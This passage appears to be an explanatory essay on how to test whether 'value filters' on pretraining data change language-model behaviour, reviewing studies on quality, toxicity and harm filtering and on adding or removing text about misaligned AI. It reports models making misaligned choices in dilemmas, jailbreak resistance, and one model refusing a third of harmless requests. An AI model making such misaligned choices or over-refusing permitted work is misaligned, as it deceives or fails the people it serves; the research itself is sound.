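| Stricter educational filter | 65% |
| Value filter | 66% |

The value filter produces a six-point gain over the baseline. Removing documents at random produces no gain, so the smaller corpus doesn't explain the improvement. But a stricter educational filter produces a five-point gain, only one point less than the value filter.

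The one-point advantage could easily be chance, because two models trained on the same data differ a little if they start from different random settings, or seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. The six-point gain is much larger than that. Detecting a real one-point advantage with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each kind.

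Few developers would pay for 32 training runs. Minder and colleagues needed about 790 GPU-hours to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, so 32 runs of that size would take about 25,000 GPU-hours. For their larger model, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the total would be about 200,000.

Even if the value and educational filters produce similar gains, they might remove different documents and help for different reasons. The developer can test this by training one model with both filters and another with the same total amount of data removed at random. If the model with both filters reaches about 71%, the filters' effects add up and the value filter is worth having. If it stays near 66%, the value filter adds little to the educational one.

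The matched runs might also differ widely, perhaps with the high-value model making considerate choices 70% of the time and the low-value model 58%. That would mean values matter in training but the filter uses them poorly, probably because most of the documents it removes are also low in educational quality.

### What early filtering experiments showed

The first large public comparison of quality and toxicity filters predates value filtering. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. Their quality classifier, which Google had also used for its PaLM model, favoured text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They measured toxicity with Perspective API.

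Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than the rest, although the researchers had expected toxic documents to be of low quality. This is partly because books are well edited but often contain strong language and erotic scenes. High-quality and low-quality documents also differed little in average toxicity.

The team then trained models with ordinary filters, which removed the worst documents, and inverse filters, which removed the best. These are some of the results for C4, as percentage changes from a model trained on the full dataset:

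| Filter | Data kept | Question answering | Toxic text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes low quality | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Removes high quality | 73% | -3.1% | +9.7% |
| Removes high toxicity | 76% | -2.0% | -35.0% |
| Removes low toxicity | 92% | +1.7% | +15.6% |

The two quality filters kept the same amount of data, so the gap between them in question answering must come from which documents they kept, or from chance. Toxic text increased under both the ordinary filter and the inverse filter, which makes it doubtful that high-quality text makes models more toxic. A developer who had tested only the ordinary filter might have concluded that it does.

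An inverse run, which removes the same number of high-value documents instead, would be just as useful for testing a value filter. If removing low-value documents improves behaviour because of their values, the inverse run should make behaviour worse. If both runs improve behaviour, something other than the documents' values is responsible.

Some of these changes may be noise. Longpre and colleagues report two different sets of scores for training on all of C4, and the table's 11.1% rise in toxic text would be about 6% if measured against the other set. The 35% fall is too large to be explained by this difference. However, the team used Perspective API both to filter the documents and to score the models' output, so part of that fall could reflect peculiarities of the tool.

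Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic language, even after the team had fine-tuned them for that task. The strictest filter reduced this ability by 5.2%, while the inverse filter raised it by 1.4%. The team acknowledges that the losses in question answering may simply be due to having less data, since it didn't train a comparison model with data removed at random. A value filter could also weaken recognition, if a model that has rarely read a defence of cruelty is worse at spotting one. Testers should therefore measure whether a model recognises bad values as well as whether it acts on them.

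A document type's quality score didn't predict whether filtering would help the model on that type of material. Academic and biomedical text had low quality scores, yet removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved answers to academic and biomedical questions by more than 6%. The same filtering made answers to questions about books 2.2% worse, although books had high scores. The correlation between value scores and educational scores may predict just as poorly how a value filter changes a model.

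### Masking harmful documents

Minder and colleagues come closer to testing a value filter, because they measured the values of the trained models. At each of their two sizes, they compared five models that received the same post-training:

- an unfiltered model;
- a filtered model, which learned nothing from documents with a SafeLM safety score of 3 or more (27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total);
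- three models that also learned to write short reflections on documents, based on a constitution. One saw the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage, and one in both.

The main test of values used dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, such as reporting fabricated results in a drug trial or hiding them to keep a life-saving drug available. At the larger model size, reflections throughout pretraining reduced the share of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with the unfiltered model. Filtering did not produce a comparable improvement.

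The team also ranked 16 values by how often they won out in a model's choices. The filtered and unfiltered models both prioritised learning and creativity, whereas truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the two models with reflections throughout pretraining. All three reflection models also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, better than the filtered one did.

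The filter used SafeLM's estimate of harm, not the constitution, so these results are not evidence against value filtering. A polite argument that the strong owe nothing to the weak might get a low harm score and stay in the training data.

The experiment is also a weak test of harm filtering. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 975 documents that SafeLM had given its highest harm score. Claude agreed on only 2.7% and considered 61% benign. SafeLM's typical mistakes included website registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Claude also gave a lower rating to 85% of the documents that SafeLM had scored 3. If these samples are typical, at least 62% of the masked documents should have been below the cut-off. The filter may have had little effect because most of what it removed was harmless.

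In a separate experiment with the smaller model, the team kept the reflections but masked the harmful documents. On a test of whether a model's choices follow the constitution, this model did about as well as one trained without reflections. The reflections seem to have worked better when the model also learned from the harmful text, which is a reason to doubt that removing bad documents always helps.

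The improvement on the dilemmas was 18 points for the larger model but only about 2 points for the smaller one. A developer who tests a value filter on small models to save money could therefore miss an effect that appears in larger ones.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues got a much larger effect from filtering, but they did it by removing a topic. They wanted to know whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Their keyword filter targeted general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

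They also trained two models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, written by language models, that made up about 1% of the training data. In one set of documents, AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. In the other, they behave badly. The team then tested all four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on questions that offer an AI system one aligned and one misaligned action. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

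| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points, but this doesn't show that the values in the removed text were responsible. The filter would remove a thoughtful essay on making AI safe along with a story about a homicidal robot, whereas a value filter would keep the essay. To separate values from topic, a tester could remove only the AI documents that approve of misaligned behaviour in one training run, and the same number of other AI documents in another.

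The two sets of synthetic documents are more closely matched. They cover the same scenarios in the same kinds of format, with about 2,800 documents of each type per scenario. The resulting models differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions, so the conduct that documents describe can have a large effect even when their topic is the same.

A value filter would probably have a weaker effect than the synthetic documents. The team based those documents on the article questions, though not the textbook questions, while a filter can only choose from existing pages. Most of the difference came from adding good examples. Adding bad examples raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions, so a filter that only removes bad documents may achieve less than adding good ones.

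After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, including *Safety Pretraining* by Maini and colleagues, as evidence that some toxic text in pretraining can make the final model safer. As noted earlier, toxicity filters also make models worse at recognising toxic language. Together, these findings suggest that a value filter could improve a model before post-training but leave it no better, or even worse, afterwards.

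#### Checking capabilities

Tice and colleagues checked whether the changes had made the models less capable. Across seven benchmarks, the average score after post-training was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.48 for the filtered one and 0.45 for the one with documents about aligned AI. Much of that last model's loss came from two benchmarks, with scores falling from 0.85 to 0.74 on easy science questions and from 0.66 to 0.55 on physical common sense. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different seeds, so the filtered model's 0.01 drop may be noise.

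A value filter needs the same checks, since a less capable model may choose differently only because it understands the questions less well. Testers should also count refusals of harmless requests. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the published SafeLM model resisted jailbreaks better than their small models, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their models did.

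#### Testing late in training

Tice and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less compute. They trained an already pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about aligned AI. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A tester could compare matched high-value and low-value documents in the same way, without training each model from scratch.

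If such a late test found no difference between high-value and low-value documents, the result would be hard to interpret, because the documents could still have different effects over the whole of pretraining. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, reflections that appeared only in the final stage improved resistance to jailbreaks but didn't change which values the model prioritised.

### What redundancy would mean for developers

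If the real results resemble the invented ones, and combining the value filter with the educational filter adds nothing, the developer could drop the value filter and raise the cut-off on the educational scores it already has. This would save the cost of building and running a value scorer.

If value scores mostly duplicate educational-quality scores, a developer who credited value filtering with making its model more considerate would be describing the effect of educational filtering. Other developers might then spend months refining the wording of a constitution that makes no difference to the result. Scoring the same documents with a very different rubric, such as one that rewards respect for tradition instead of concern for others, would test this directly. If nearly the same documents pass under both rubrics, the rubrics' values aren't determining which documents are kept.

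A redundant value filter would also inherit the educational filter's biases, such as FineWeb-Edu's preference for certain topics and its apparent tendency to remove casual writing. Removing casual writing is questionable even as a judgement about usefulness, and in a value filter it would imply that people who write this way have worse values. Using both filters would strengthen the bias, since the second would remove more of the same kinds of text. Developers can check for this bias by comparing the topics and dialects of the removed documents with those of a random sample.

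### Why correlations can't replace training runs

Even if a value score correlates strongly with an educational score, filtering by each may produce different models. A small share of the training data can have a large effect, as Tice and colleagues showed by adding 5 billion tokens to a corpus of 500 billion. Two filters that agree on 99% of the text they keep could still differ by about that share. Ordinary web pages would probably have less influence than documents written to change a model's behavior, but a developer can't tell how much less from the correlation.

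A score can also be distinct from the others and still be useless for filtering. For example, a developer could score each document using a scrambled version of its web address. The score would be perfectly reliable and have essentially no correlation with educational quality, toxicity or anything else of interest, but filtering by it would remove documents at random. A good value score could be nearly as useless if the documents it removes are too rare to affect the model, or if post-training cancels out their influence.
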